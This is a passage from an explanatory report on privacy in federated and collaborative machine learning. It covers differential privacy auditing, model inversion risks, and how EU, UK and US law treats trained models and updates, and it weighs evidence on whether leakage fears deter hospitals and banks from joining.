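Testing different settings also uses up privacy because, as Wu and colleagues point out, settings chosen by looking at the data can carry information about it. To choose settings privately for the warfarin formula, they split the data into 25 parts, trained a model with different settings on each of 24 parts, and used the last part to pick one model at random, with more accurate models more likely to be picked. Each model was trained on only a small fraction of the patients, which helps explain why this version needed ε = 0.3 to be accurate, while the version with settings fixed in advance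 needed only 0.1.

Mohammadi and colleagues correctly explain that queries to a finished private model use up no more of the privacy budget, but elsewhere they say that repeated queries do, and recommend refusing them once the budget has run out. That advice applies only to systems that go back to the patients' data to answer a query. Retraining the model on the same patients does use more of the budget, so a consortium needs a running total of the budget used for each patient.

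The review also found that many studies leave out information a partner would need to judge the guarantee. Of the studies that used methods other than DP-SGD, more than a third did not report ε, δ or how they were calculated. The review recommends reporting all of these, along with the clipping length and the model's accuracy with and without privacy.

### Auditing the guarantee

A correct proof does not guarantee privacy if the software has a bug, such as clipping the average gradient of a batch instead of each patient's gradient. An auditor can look for such bugs by training many models with a planted record and many without it, then testing whether an attacker can tell which models were trained on the record.

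Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a planted record and 1,000 without it, and the attacker says "planted" for 600 of the first group and 50 of the second, a ratio of 12. If δ is close to zero, ε = 1 allows a ratio of at most about 2.7, so a hospital that claimed ε = 1 must have made a mistake. The true ε is at least the natural logarithm of 12, or about 2.5, before allowing for chance.

Auditors assume a worst-case attacker who already has the record and can control the training settings, because the guarantee is supposed to hold even against that attacker. An audit can disprove a guarantee but cannot confirm one, because a better attacker might show that the true ε is much higher. If the attacker had managed a ratio of only 1.5, the true ε could be anything above 0.4.

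Medical researchers rarely test thoroughly whether differential privacy stops inversion. Mohammadi and colleagues found that most studies that ran attacks used membership inference, and that few tested their defenses at more than one privacy budget. In federated training, two of the studies found that private training made gradient inversion much less accurate but did not eliminate the leakage.

An audit with planted records also does not measure the risk to patients outside the training data. A consortium that wants to release a dosing formula needs a separate test that runs the inversion attack on such patients and compares the results with guesses made without the formula. If the formula helps the attacker, a smaller privacy budget will protect those patients only by making the doses worse.

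## Does the law treat a trained model as personal data?

When a consortium releases a dosing formula, its legal duties depend partly on whether the formula counts as data about the patients whose records trained it. The main EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Patients' records are personal data, so a hospital needs a legal basis to train on them. If the trained model is personal data too, every institution that receives it also needs a legal basis, and for health data it needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent or scientific research. Patients might then have the right to find out who holds the model, or to have their data removed from it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it. The same question arises for every update a hospital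 sends during training.

### A model as a coded copy of its data

Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued in *Algorithms that remember* that inversion could bring some models under the GDPR. They compared an invertible model to pseudonymized data, such as hospital records in which codes replace names. Those records remain personal data because a list of the codes, kept elsewhere, can link them to people again. They compared the attacker's other information about the same people to that list. In the warfarin attack, the formula would be the coded records, and a table of patients' ages, weights and doses would be the list.

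The comparison is simplest when one institution holds both the model and the identifying information. When different parties hold them, Veale and colleagues rely on *Breyer*, a 2016 case about a German government website that recorded its visitors' internet addresses. Only the visitors' internet providers could match the addresses to names, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that one party need not hold all the identifying information. Veale and colleagues also count membership in a training set as personal data, because the court has read "any information" to include trivial facts about a person.

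Some models contain training records. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, keeps some of its training examples because it needs them to make predictions, so a hospital that shares one trained on patient records also shares some of those records.

Veale and colleagues worked out what would follow if a model were personal data:

- An institution that received the model and could not contact the patients might have to publish where it came from.
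- A patient could ask the hospital to erase her data from the model. The hospital would have to retrain it or alter it afterward, and methods for altering it were still largely untested.
- A patient who objected to the use of her data might be able to veto any use of the model. Veale and colleagues consider this reading possible but probably disproportionate.
- If a hospital shared a model without a legal basis and someone inverted it, the hospital would probably have committed a data breach.

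Veale and colleagues also object to their own argument, calling it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw. Two insurers could use two models to profile the same applicants, and only the customers whose data trained the leakier model would gain any rights over it. They also knew of no inversion attack outside research.

Another objection is that Veale and colleagues cite the most impressive figures from the 2015 survey and face attacks but leave out how few respondents the survey attack identified. Their legal argument also assumes that an attacker does better on people in the training data than on others. That gap was small for the warfarin formula, so the argument barely applies to it, though it applies well to a decision tree that exposes individual respondents.

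### The European regulators' test

In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

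The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. The decision tree trained on the marriage survey would fail that standard, although the attack on it missed nearly everyone. The EDPB also counts inaccurate data about a person as personal data, because a wrong guess is still information about them.

Authorities may treat a model that only employees can use more leniently than one that anyone can download. But the EDPB also wants them to consider direct access to the model, so a hospital cannot rely entirely on a query interface. In a consortium, every member has direct access because each holds the parameters.

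According to the EDPB, a model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as a voice generator that imitates a particular person, can never be anonymous. A model that identifies employees from photographs to unlock a drug cabinet arguably falls into the same category.

The test covers only people whose data went into training. A dosing formula could pass it and still help an insurer guess the genotype of a woman whose data was not used. The GDPR would apply to the insurer when it ran the formula on her details, but she would have no rights over the formula itself.

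The opinion also leaves open a question from the dispute between McSherry and Cormode, which is whether guessing a participant's genotype from the formula counts as extracting her personal data when an attacker could have guessed it equally well without her record. If it does, almost any accurate medical formula would fail the test. If only the extra accuracy from her participation counts, the test is close to what differential privacy measures. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would make a published finding about genes and doses personal data about everyone in the study.

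The EDPB lists evidence that an authority may consider, none of it conclusive:

- steps taken during training, including measures against overfitting and, "crucially", techniques such as differential privacy
- tests against attribute and membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data
- the amount of training data compared with the number of parameters, which also matters for the attack by Haim and colleagues
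- records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results

The EDPB warns that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks tested. Its caution is justified, since several defenses against face inversion failed as soon as researchers changed the attacker's settings. If a hospital cannot document its claim that a model is anonymous, the data protection authority may find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate GDPR compliance.

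Whether a model counts as personal data also matters if one member trained on patients' records unlawfully. If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use. Otherwise, a hospital that uses the model should have checked whether its developer broke the law.

The opinion is guidance, and only the GDPR is binding law. National authorities are expected to take "utmost account" of the opinion, so a European hospital should plan to meet its test.

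### The case that language models store no personal data

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite position on language models. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts from the way these models split text into tokens. A name such as Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training stores only how such fragments tend to follow one another. The authority argues that neither the fragments nor these relationships relate to a particular person, unlike an internet address or a vehicle's identification number. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the complete training data.

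The Hamburg DPA responds to the argument from extraction attacks by citing the part of *Breyer* that excludes identification by illegal means or with disproportionate effort. Most users lack the skill to attack a model, and an attacker needs the original data to tell a memorized fact from an invented one. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may also be illegal in Germany.

This reasoning is weak for a hospital consortium. A partner hospital holds the parameters, so it has no safeguards to bypass. The authority concedes that models adapted to specific tasks sometimes reproduce training data, and hospitals are likely to make such models. The argument about tokens also does not apply to a face-recognition model, which has a separate output for each person.

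The Hamburg authority may have abandoned this position. Pesch (2025), in a submission to a German consultation, reports that according to two independent sources it did so explicitly at a court hearing in Cologne. The BfDI (2025), the federal commissioner who opened that consultation, had already stated that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that a model's status depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that would identify a person. By that reasoning, the same model could be personal data in a research laboratory that tests it with patients' names and anonymous in a clinic that uses it only to summarize drug leaflets.

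### Court rulings since the opinion

In May 2025, the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused to stop Meta from training AI on the data of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, heise online's *Urgent decision* reported. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing generative AI, that it needed the data, and that users' rights did not outweigh that interest. The case was about whether Meta could train on the data, so it does not settle what a finished model contains. The ruling also does little to help hospitals, because a legitimate interest is not one of the Article 9 exceptions for health data.

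A September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice matters more for updates. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had sent a consulting firm coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, and kept the means of linking the codes to names. The court held that coded data are personal data for a holder who can reasonably identify the people, but not necessarily for other holders. The agency could identify them, so it still had to consider its duty to tell them who would receive their data.

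By the same logic, an update could be personal data for the hospital that sends it but not for the server. Secure aggregation would strengthen that argument, because the server sees only the sum of the updates. Without it, a server that can reconstruct a head scan or a DNA sequence may be able to identify the patient. If another member hospital has also treated her, it could recognize a record that the server could not link to her.

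### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have written this holder-by-holder approach into the definition of personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary in favor of the change, presents it as codifying existing case law. The European data protection supervisor argued that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data," according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

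The member states, negotiating as the Council, dropped the new definition and worked on a separate article about pseudonymized data. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that, under a September 2026 draft, such data would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the individual. An earlier draft by the Council of the EU (2026) had added a paragraph on what happens when a recipient passes the data on. A consortium would need that point settled, because its server returns what it receives to hospitals that have patients' records.

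The Council's position, agreed on October 21, 2026, keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymization. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), it would also let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, though people could still object. The campaign group noyb warns in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would almost always prevail. That dispute is about the legal basis for training, not about whether the resulting model is personal data.

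None of these changes is in force. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and the two bodies must then negotiate a final text.

### British guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. In a 2019 post, *Privacy attacks on AI models*, it warned organizations against assuming that nobody can infer training data from a model's predictions. The ICO's audit checklist, *Information security and integrity*, recommends restricting access to a model's code and properties and closely monitoring third parties who use the model. It also recommends weighing the benefits of explaining a model's predictions against the greater risk of inversion. Oksuz and colleagues' review of attacks that exploit explanations supports that advice.

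For federated learning, the ICO recommends first doing a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people. The assessment should cover leakage through gradients as well as through the finished model, according to a Responsible Technology Adoption Unit post. The ICO's page on federated learning suggests using differential privacy to hide whose information a model used, and says this works better with more people. It also recommends encrypted connections, which protect the data from eavesdroppers but not from the server.

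The ICO's advice also includes a "motivated intruder" test, according to UKAuthority's *ICO provides considerations for use of federated learning*. In this test, someone tries to identify people from the information an organization plans to release. In the ICO's 2012 code on anonymization, the intruder is competent and determined but has no specialist skills such as hacking. Such a person could not carry out gradient inversion, so a consortium would need a tester who can run the published attacks.

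### Health data in the United States

American hospitals follow the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). These rules do not restrict health information that a hospital has properly de-identified. Section 164.514 gives two ways to de-identify it.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The list was written for records, so a model update, which contains no readable names or dates, could pass without anyone considering inversion. Under official guidance from 2012, knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge, so a hospital that has read about gradient inversion could still use this method.

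Under the expert determination method, a person with suitable statistical experience must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The guidance gives no universal number for "very small". The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the information, together with other reasonably available information. This is narrower than the European test, which considers anyone reasonably likely to obtain the model.

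Both methods address whether people can be identified, but the warfarin attacker already knows who the patient is and wants to learn her genotype. An expert could therefore reasonably conclude that a dosing formula is de-identified even though it can be used for attribute inference.

A hospital that doubts whether its updates are de-identified can still share a limited data set for research if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. A limited data set may include dates and towns but not names or record numbers. The hospital can also share protected information with a company that runs the server on the hospitals' behalf, under a contract that binds the company to HIPAA's safeguards.

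### Confidentiality in banking

American banks must generally give customers notice and a chance to opt out before sharing their personal information with unaffiliated companies. The federal privacy rule, Regulation P, exempts information that does not identify a consumer, such as aggregate data without names or account numbers. A model or a model update looks like aggregate data, but the rule does not explain how to treat one that a skilled attacker could turn back into records. The underlying statute also allows sharing to prevent fraud, so banks that train a fraud detector together may not need to decide whether the model is exempt.

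Money laundering is a harder case because a bank that suspects it files a confidential report with the government and may not reveal that the report exists. If several banks train a detector on customers labeled by whether their bank filed a report, an update calculated from one customer's record can reveal her label. Anyone who could link that update to her would learn whether a report was filed. Banks that register with the Treasury may share information about suspected laundering with one another, but that permission does not cover the reports. The banks could avoid the problem by using labels that do not depend on whether a report was filed.

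In England, a bank's duty of confidentiality comes from the 1924 case *Tournier*. A bank may disclose a customer's information if the law compels it, if it has a duty to the public, if its own interests require it or if the customer consents. The duty predates machine learning and has no technical standard for anonymous data. British banks must also follow the ICO's guidance, and banks in the EU must follow the GDPR and national secrecy laws.

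### What counts as low risk

| Rules | What the institution must show | Evidence that can support it | Privacy budget (ε) named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | Insignificant likelihood of obtaining any training subject's data | Attack tests, differential privacy, limits on access, documentation | None |
| ICO advice on federated learning | That it has assessed the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level | Impact assessment, intruder test, differential privacy, limits on access | None |
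| HIPAA, expert determination | Very small risk of identification by an anticipated recipient | A documented expert analysis, which could include any of the above | None |
| HIPAA, Safe Harbor | No listed identifiers and no actual knowledge of a way to identify someone | Removal of the identifiers | None |
| US bank privacy rule | That the information does not identify a consumer | No method specified | None |

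An institution that uses differential privacy therefore has to choose ε and defend it. An authority might well accept that ε = 1 leaves only an insignificant likelihood of finding out who took part. The guarantee at ε = 8 is too weak to show this, so the institution would also need other evidence, such as attack tests. An ε so large that it only stops known attacks from reconstructing scans would probably not satisfy a European authority by itself, because the EDPB also lists membership inference among the attacks to test. An American expert might accept a larger ε for a model that stays within four hospitals, especially if the hospitals have signed agreements not to identify patients.

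## Do hospitals and banks stay out of collaborative learning because of inversion?

A hospital with legal approval to join a consortium can still decline. Designers of privacy protections often assume that such hospitals fear leakage and would join if protection were better. Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, tested having hospitals send only part of each model update and predicted that this would encourage more institutions to take part.

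That reasoning combines three claims: that inversion is possible, that institutions mention it when explaining their reluctance, and that it decides whether they join. Experiments have shown that inversion is possible, though often under conditions a real consortium would not meet. The other two claims are about people's motives, so the evidence has to come from the people who run or consider such projects.

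### What people in these projects report

For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025 about federated learning between organizations. Ten worked for suppliers of software and infrastructure, and seven were researchers. Only four worked for organizations that own the data, two in healthcare and two in finance. Eleven of the 21 described systems that were already running.

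Kuo and colleagues also sorted the 200 most cited papers on the subject by the problems they address, and compared these with the problems raised in the interviews. On privacy, the papers dealt most often with information leaking from models, while the interviewees talked most about legal requirements. Few interviewees mentioned the amount of communication between sites, which much of the research focuses on.

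The interviewees described these obstacles:

| Obstacle | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Legal agreements | Each partner's legal team has to approve the project, and privacy laws differ between states, provinces and countries |
| Incompatible data | Partners use different file formats and names, so one partner's "address" is another's "location", and some companies keep their data in Excel sheets |
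| Unclear benefit | Managers want the shared model to match one trained on pooled data, which the law often prevents them from building |
| Fear of helping competitors | Partners with the least data tend to gain the most, so networks form among organizations of similar size |
| Cost and staff | Few people have all the skills needed, and some hospital IT departments refuse to give outsiders administrator access |
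| Leakage | Some groups were working on encryption or differential privacy, while others said their projects did not need them |

The study counts how often people raised a topic, not how often that topic stopped a project. It describes one project, a fraud detector built with a company, that failed for reasons unrelated to leakage. A researcher who worked on it thought it failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did. The company would not even tell them its fraud rate, so they used typical industry figures.

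All the interviewees said that their projects relied on contracts between organizations that already had a relationship. The contracts cover matters such as the training procedure, access to the model and penalties for violations. They let a partner take action against anyone who carries out an attack, though they don't make an attack harder. Each deployed network also had a single trusted coordinator that ran it. One supplier reassured its partners by explaining that no data left their sites and pointing to its accreditations and regulatory staff. It did not use privacy-enhancing technology because its collaborations "don't require it".

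Others wanted more technical protection. A privacy researcher said that testing different values of ε and different clipping lengths would give people confidence. An interviewee from a financial organization expected that partners would eventually be unwilling to trust one central party. But neither described an institution that refused to join without such protection.

The interviewees had experience with federated learning, so the study would largely miss a hospital whose privacy officer rejected the idea at the first meeting. The data owners talked relatively more about models and data, while the suppliers talked more about systems, privacy and standards. Four people are too few to represent hospitals and banks, but this difference is a reason to be careful when a supplier explains why its customers hesitate.

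### Trust, staff and agreements

A network of nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia spent 2022 to 2025 learning to train language models on clinical notes. The models were meant to detect medical implants and harmful drug reactions. Two participants describe the experience in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026). They mention model inversion, gradient leakage and membership inference, and think many projects protect against them inadequately.

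They nevertheless describe the main difficulty as legal and organizational. Configuring firewalls took weeks, but the partners spent months writing a common model of cooperation and a code of conduct, because each institution needed formal rules on risk and liability. Even "data quality" meant different things to clinicians, lawyers and computer scientists. Nobody had a good answer to who owns a model trained on data from several countries. Peltonen and Chomutare call it naive to assume that a technical guarantee makes institutions trust one another.

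The article is a commentary on one project and argues for a position, but its writers had no reason to play down leakage, and their account agrees with the interviews. It lists "divergent interpretations of privacy and risk" among the problems, which shows how hard it is to separate privacy from the other obstacles. The partners disagreed about what the risk was, and a smaller ε would not have settled that by itself.

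Surveys cover more people but give less insight into motives. In November 2021, the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre asked 67 people involved in heart-imaging research about federated learning. Williams, MacArthur and colleagues (2025), in *New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research*, report that 12 were using it, 3 had used it before, 21 planned to use it, and 31 neither used it nor planned to. All 12 current users worked at universities.

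The survey doesn't show that fear kept the 31 out, because respondents reported what they were doing, not why. They were also individuals, most of them researchers, and few would have had the authority to commit a hospital. The reasons came from a separate workshop, where participants listed privacy mainly as an advantage of federated learning, because data remain with the hospital that controls them. The drawbacks they listed included "potential new data security challenges", the cost of equipment and expertise, the lack of a common data format and doubts about who would own the results. Some expected federated learning to simplify approvals, and others expected it to complicate them.

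Research on data sharing in general suggests the same. *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools* combines a review with 15 interviews in Thailand. The interviewees named incompatible records, too little staff time and weak incentives to share data outside the organization as barriers.

Ethics reviews and data use agreements often take 6 to 12 months, according to *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025). The agreements specify what partners may do with the data, how long they may keep it, who gets access and who owns the trained model. It often remains unclear who is liable if the model contributes to a wrong diagnosis. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* adds that organizers have to win over each site's IT department and governance staff, and may have to negotiate contracts under several legal systems.

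### Who gains from joining

A large hospital may have little to gain from collaborative training. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals to compare models trained at one hospital with models trained across all of them. Federated training raised the average AUC of a neural network by 0.060 and that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by 0.053, but that of logistic regression by only 0.002. Most of the substantial gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

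Hospitals have reasons to stay out of collaborative training that privacy technology cannot remove. The hospital with the most records contributes most to the model, exposes the most patients and improves its own predictions least. Joining also helps any nearby rival that has few records. A hospital might do better to free-ride, waiting to use the finished model without contributing. *Hospital Participation in Federated Learning* compares free-riding with local and federated training for predicting prostate cancer risk at 19 hospitals.

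Interviewees told Kuo and colleagues that collaboration is easier when partners do not compete, for example because they hold different kinds of data or pursue a social good. Two small competitors may also work together to compete with a larger one. Contracts that require every member to contribute a similar amount of data reduce unfairness, but they exclude the small hospitals that would benefit most.

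### Twenty institutes in a pandemic

The EXAM study is one of the best-known collaborations of this kind. In 2020, 20 institutes in North and South America, Europe and Asia trained a model to predict how much oxygen support a patient with COVID-19 symptoms would need within 24 and 72 hours of reaching the emergency department. The model used one chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The institutes prepared 16,148 cases in all.

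The sites trained it by federated averaging. The table shows the average AUC for the 24-hour prediction.

| Tested on | Models trained at one site | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| That site's own patients | 0.795 | 0.920 |
| Patients from all the sites | 0.667 | 0.920 |

Sites with few patients or few severe cases gained a great deal, as in Brazil. The model also worked at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training. At the largest of them, it identified 95% of the patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours and ruled out 88% of the others.

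A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, developed the original algorithm in March 2020. Recruitment for the federated study began in June, the participants ran 140 experiments between August and October, and the refined model was public by the end of October. The first sites must have settled their terms within about two months, far less than the usual 6 to 12 months. The circumstances were unusually favorable, because the pandemic made the work urgent and five of the sites belonged to Mass General Brigham and shared one ethics approval. Ethics boards at most of the other sites waived patients' consent.

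Flores and colleagues mention both inversion and the reconstruction of images from gradients. They encrypted the connections to the server, and found that the model performed about as well when each site sent only the largest 25% of its parameter changes. They group this partial sharing with differential privacy, but leaving out the smaller changes adds no noise and sets no limit on what an attacker can learn. Partial sharing resembles the pruning that defeated an early gradient attack but only weakened the more recent ARES.

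The organizers believe that the privacy of federated learning encouraged institutes to take part. That is plausible, but the privacy they mean comes from leaving the records where they are. This is evidence that hospitals did not want to send their records away, but not that they worried about what an attacker could extract from the updates. The organizers did not publish a poll of the sites, and the urgency of the pandemic could explain the participation equally well. Twenty sites joined even though the project offered no formal privacy guarantee and the finished model became public.

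### Eight German heart centers

A more recent project suggests the pandemic was not the only reason hospitals accepted these terms. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 8,104 heart CT scans from eight German university hospitals. The patients had a narrowed aortic valve that doctors replaced through a catheter. To choose the size of the replacement valve, a doctor needs to locate several landmarks on the scan and measure the calcium deposits around the original valve.

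Experts had marked only some of the scans, and the most basic landmarks were the one type of marking every hospital had. The team therefore trained a separate network for each type of marking. These networks marked the remaining scans, and a larger network learned from their output, a method called knowledge distillation.

The table compares the final network with the same kind of network trained at one hospital. The first two rows give the average error in millimeters, so lower is better. The last row gives the overlap with an expert's outline, where 1 is perfect.

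| Task | Hospitals in training: one-hospital model | Hospitals in training: joint model | Other hospitals: one-hospital model | Other hospitals: joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve and artery landmarks | 2.66 mm | 3.04 mm | 4.89 mm | 3.54 mm |
| Membrane between the heart's chambers | 3.96 mm | 2.95 mm | 4.06 mm | 3.29 mm |
| Calcium deposits | 0.709 | 0.646 | 0.466 | 0.670 |

The joint model did better than the one-hospital models at every task on scans from hospitals it had not seen. On scans from the hospitals that trained it, it did worse at two of the three tasks, so a hospital that cares only about its own patients might reasonably wonder why it should take part. Some of the improvement came from extra scans that the first networks had marked, rather than from collaboration.

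Setting up the system took considerable practical work, including many conference calls. Every hospital bought the same computer, but each needed its own installation and network settings. The hospitals allowed only connections that started inside their own networks, and some could not export all their scans from their archives. Most of the ethics committees' file numbers date from 2021, and one dates from 2024, so the partners probably did not all get approval at the same time.

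The boards approved the use of old scans without patients' consent, reasoning that no participant in the network would receive any data. That is true of the scans, but it leaves out what the updates might contain, a question an expert in gradient inversion would have raised.

Tölle and colleagues assume that the partners are honest, because the hospitals know one another and share a goal, and they treat differential privacy and encrypted computation as outside the scope of their study. They acknowledge that someone could still attack the finished model, and they published its parameters for other researchers to use, so anyone can have white-box access.

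They argue that distillation, a large dataset and little overfitting protect the patients, and claim "assured privacy guarantees". These measures probably help. A model that locates landmarks also has no class for each patient, so an ordinary inversion attack would have little to target. But none of this guarantees privacy. Balle and colleagues reconstructed images from models that barely overfitted, although their attacker knew all the other training records. The risk is probably low, but nobody has put an upper bound on it. More hospitals were joining the network when the study appeared.

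### How often projects use a formal guarantee

These two projects are typical in relying mainly on keeping records local. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies published between January 2019 and August 2026. Keeping the data at each hospital was the only privacy measure in 36 of them, and seven used differential privacy. Only six of the 68 were real-world studies, so the figures mostly describe what researchers do in simulations, which don't require any hospital to agree to take part.

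The pattern is similar outside cancer imaging. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, which covers predicting mental health risks, found that most studies added no formal privacy mechanism to federated learning. A few used differential privacy or encrypted updates, and none used secure aggregation.

Reviews disagree about how many projects reach patients, partly because they define a real application differently. Peltonen and Chomutare cite a figure of 5.2% among 612 healthcare studies, while *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* puts real-world clinical deployment at 13%. By either figure, there are few working networks in which a privacy guarantee could have influenced anyone.

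In one of the rare examples, three French hospital centers, in Toulouse, Reims and at Foch, compared the care of patients with advanced lung cancer before and after the first wave of COVID-19, and added differential privacy to the statistics they exchanged. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* describes the project as the first known real-world study to combine the two methods, federated analysis and differential privacy. The hospitals were calculating statistics, which is simpler than training a neural network. The researchers also set out to test whether differential privacy was practical, so the project cannot show whether the hospitals would have refused to take part without it.

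### Why banks want joint models

Banks have a stronger reason than hospitals to combine what they know, because criminals deliberately move money between banks. Suppose a drug dealer sends money from his account at Bank A to a shell company at Bank B. That company pays another at Bank C, which pays the dealer's sister at Bank A a "consulting fee". Each payment looks ordinary to the banks that handle it. Bank A sees the dealer pay one company and the sister receive money from a different one, but it cannot see the payment between the companies. An investigator with the records of all three banks could follow the money from the dealer's account back to his sister's.

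New ways of moving money make this harder to catch. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) points to cryptocurrencies and to instant payment systems, which leave a bank less time to notice a problem.

Ordinary federated averaging can help banks detect only some kinds of fraud. If Bank B has often seen a new type of fraud and Bank A has not, averaging can pass on the pattern. It would not reveal a loop of transactions that runs through several banks, because each bank trains only on its own records and no bank has records of the whole loop. To find the loop, the banks need a method that connects their records, which reveals more about individual customers unless cryptography hides that information.

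Pooling the records would be simplest, but confidentiality rules largely prevent it. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets American banks share some information about suspected money laundering. But according to FinRegLab's *FAQ Federated Machine Learning in Anti Financial Crime Processes* (2020), they share little in practice, mainly because of concerns about privacy, information security and competition, and uncertainty about what the law allows.

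That list is the clearest evidence that banks cite privacy, but it concerns the exchange of information about named customers, where the privacy problem is obvious. FinRegLab presents federated learning as a possible way around that problem. The list does not show that banks fear what someone could reconstruct from a model. Kuo and colleagues' interviewee at a financial organization described a different reluctance. The outside partners in the interviewee's projects did not want to talk to one another and would deal only with the organization that ran the project.

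### Experiments with artificial payments

Public bodies and payment companies have tested joint detection several times, mostly with artificial data. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, ran Project Aurora on artificial payment records. The hub reported in 2023 that joint analysis found up to three times as many money launderers as banks working separately with fixed rules, and produced up to 80% fewer false alarms.

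Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, has also experimented with federated learning. A post on Finextra, a financial technology site, cites studies by Swift and IBM in which federated models performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled data. In 2025, Swift and 13 banks tested a shared fraud detector on ten million artificial transactions. The detector was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, and Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

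The British and American governments held prize challenges for privacy technology in 2022 and 2023, including one on financial crime. In that challenge, a payment network held the transactions and the banks held information about their customers' accounts, so entrants had to connect the two without revealing either. One winning entry combined federated learning, noise modeled on differential privacy, and multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. The network could then train a highly accurate detector of unusual payments while the customer data stayed private.

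These results show that joint models could help banks and can remain usefully accurate with technical protection. They provide little evidence about why banks are reluctant to collaborate, because a bank risks nothing by joining an experiment on invented customers. A prize contest also doesn't require banks to sign contracts with partners, share costs or decide whether to trust one another.

FinTech Global's *Breaking AML barriers with federated learning* (2025) reports Consilient's view that most joint efforts end as policy statements or pilots because of legal, operational and technological hurdles. Consilient sells federated learning for detecting money laundering, so it has an interest in presenting the technology as the solution, but it does not single out leakage from models as a hurdle. The Finextra post lists inconsistent data, the difficulty of connecting new models to existing fraud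 systems, and worries that partners will take more than they give.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Institutions would have more reason to fear inversion if someone had already used it to steal records. In 2018, Veale and colleagues knew of no inversion attack outside research. The accounts of the EXAM study, the German heart centers and the Nordic network mention inversion as a possibility, but none reports an attack on a working model. Kuo and colleagues also report none from their interviews.

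The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety. A server that follows the protocol and analyzes the updates afterward leaves no trace in a hospital's systems, and someone who has downloaded a published model can attack it on his own computer. A victim would learn of the attack only if the attacker used or released what he found. There are also few working networks to attack, and a criminal who wants patient records can usually get more of them by breaking into a hospital's database, where they are complete and labeled with names. An attacker would have more reason to use inversion if databases were well protected and models circulated freely.

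Hospital managers cannot estimate the danger of inversion from past incidents, as they can with stolen laptops or ransomware. They have to rely on laboratory results, whose relevance specialists dispute, and on their own judgment of their partners.

### Does the fear decide anything?

There is some evidence that institutions cite leakage. Researchers and suppliers mention it often, and some people inside networks want stronger protection. But when participants describe what delayed or stopped a project, they talk more about contracts, staff, incompatible data and unequal benefits. Nobody has shown that inversion is a bigger obstacle than these for hospitals or banks, and the existing studies are too small and selective to rank the obstacles reliably.

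There is almost no direct evidence that inversion decides whether hospitals and banks join collaborative learning. The EXAM sites and the German hospitals joined without differential privacy, although their organizers knew about inversion. One supplier had found that its partners did not need privacy technology. None of these studies describes an institution that joined because of a particular ε or stayed out because a project lacked one.

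Leakage could still matter indirectly, through the law. If a lawyer asks for another six months to decide whether a model is anonymous under the European regulators' test, the lawyer is responding to inversion, even if the interviewer records the delay as a legal problem. The German boards waived consent because they believed that no participant would receive data. If a regulator or a court rejected that belief after a demonstration of inversion on a hospital's own model, other boards could start asking for formal guarantees. Studies that sort obstacles into separate categories would miss this connection.

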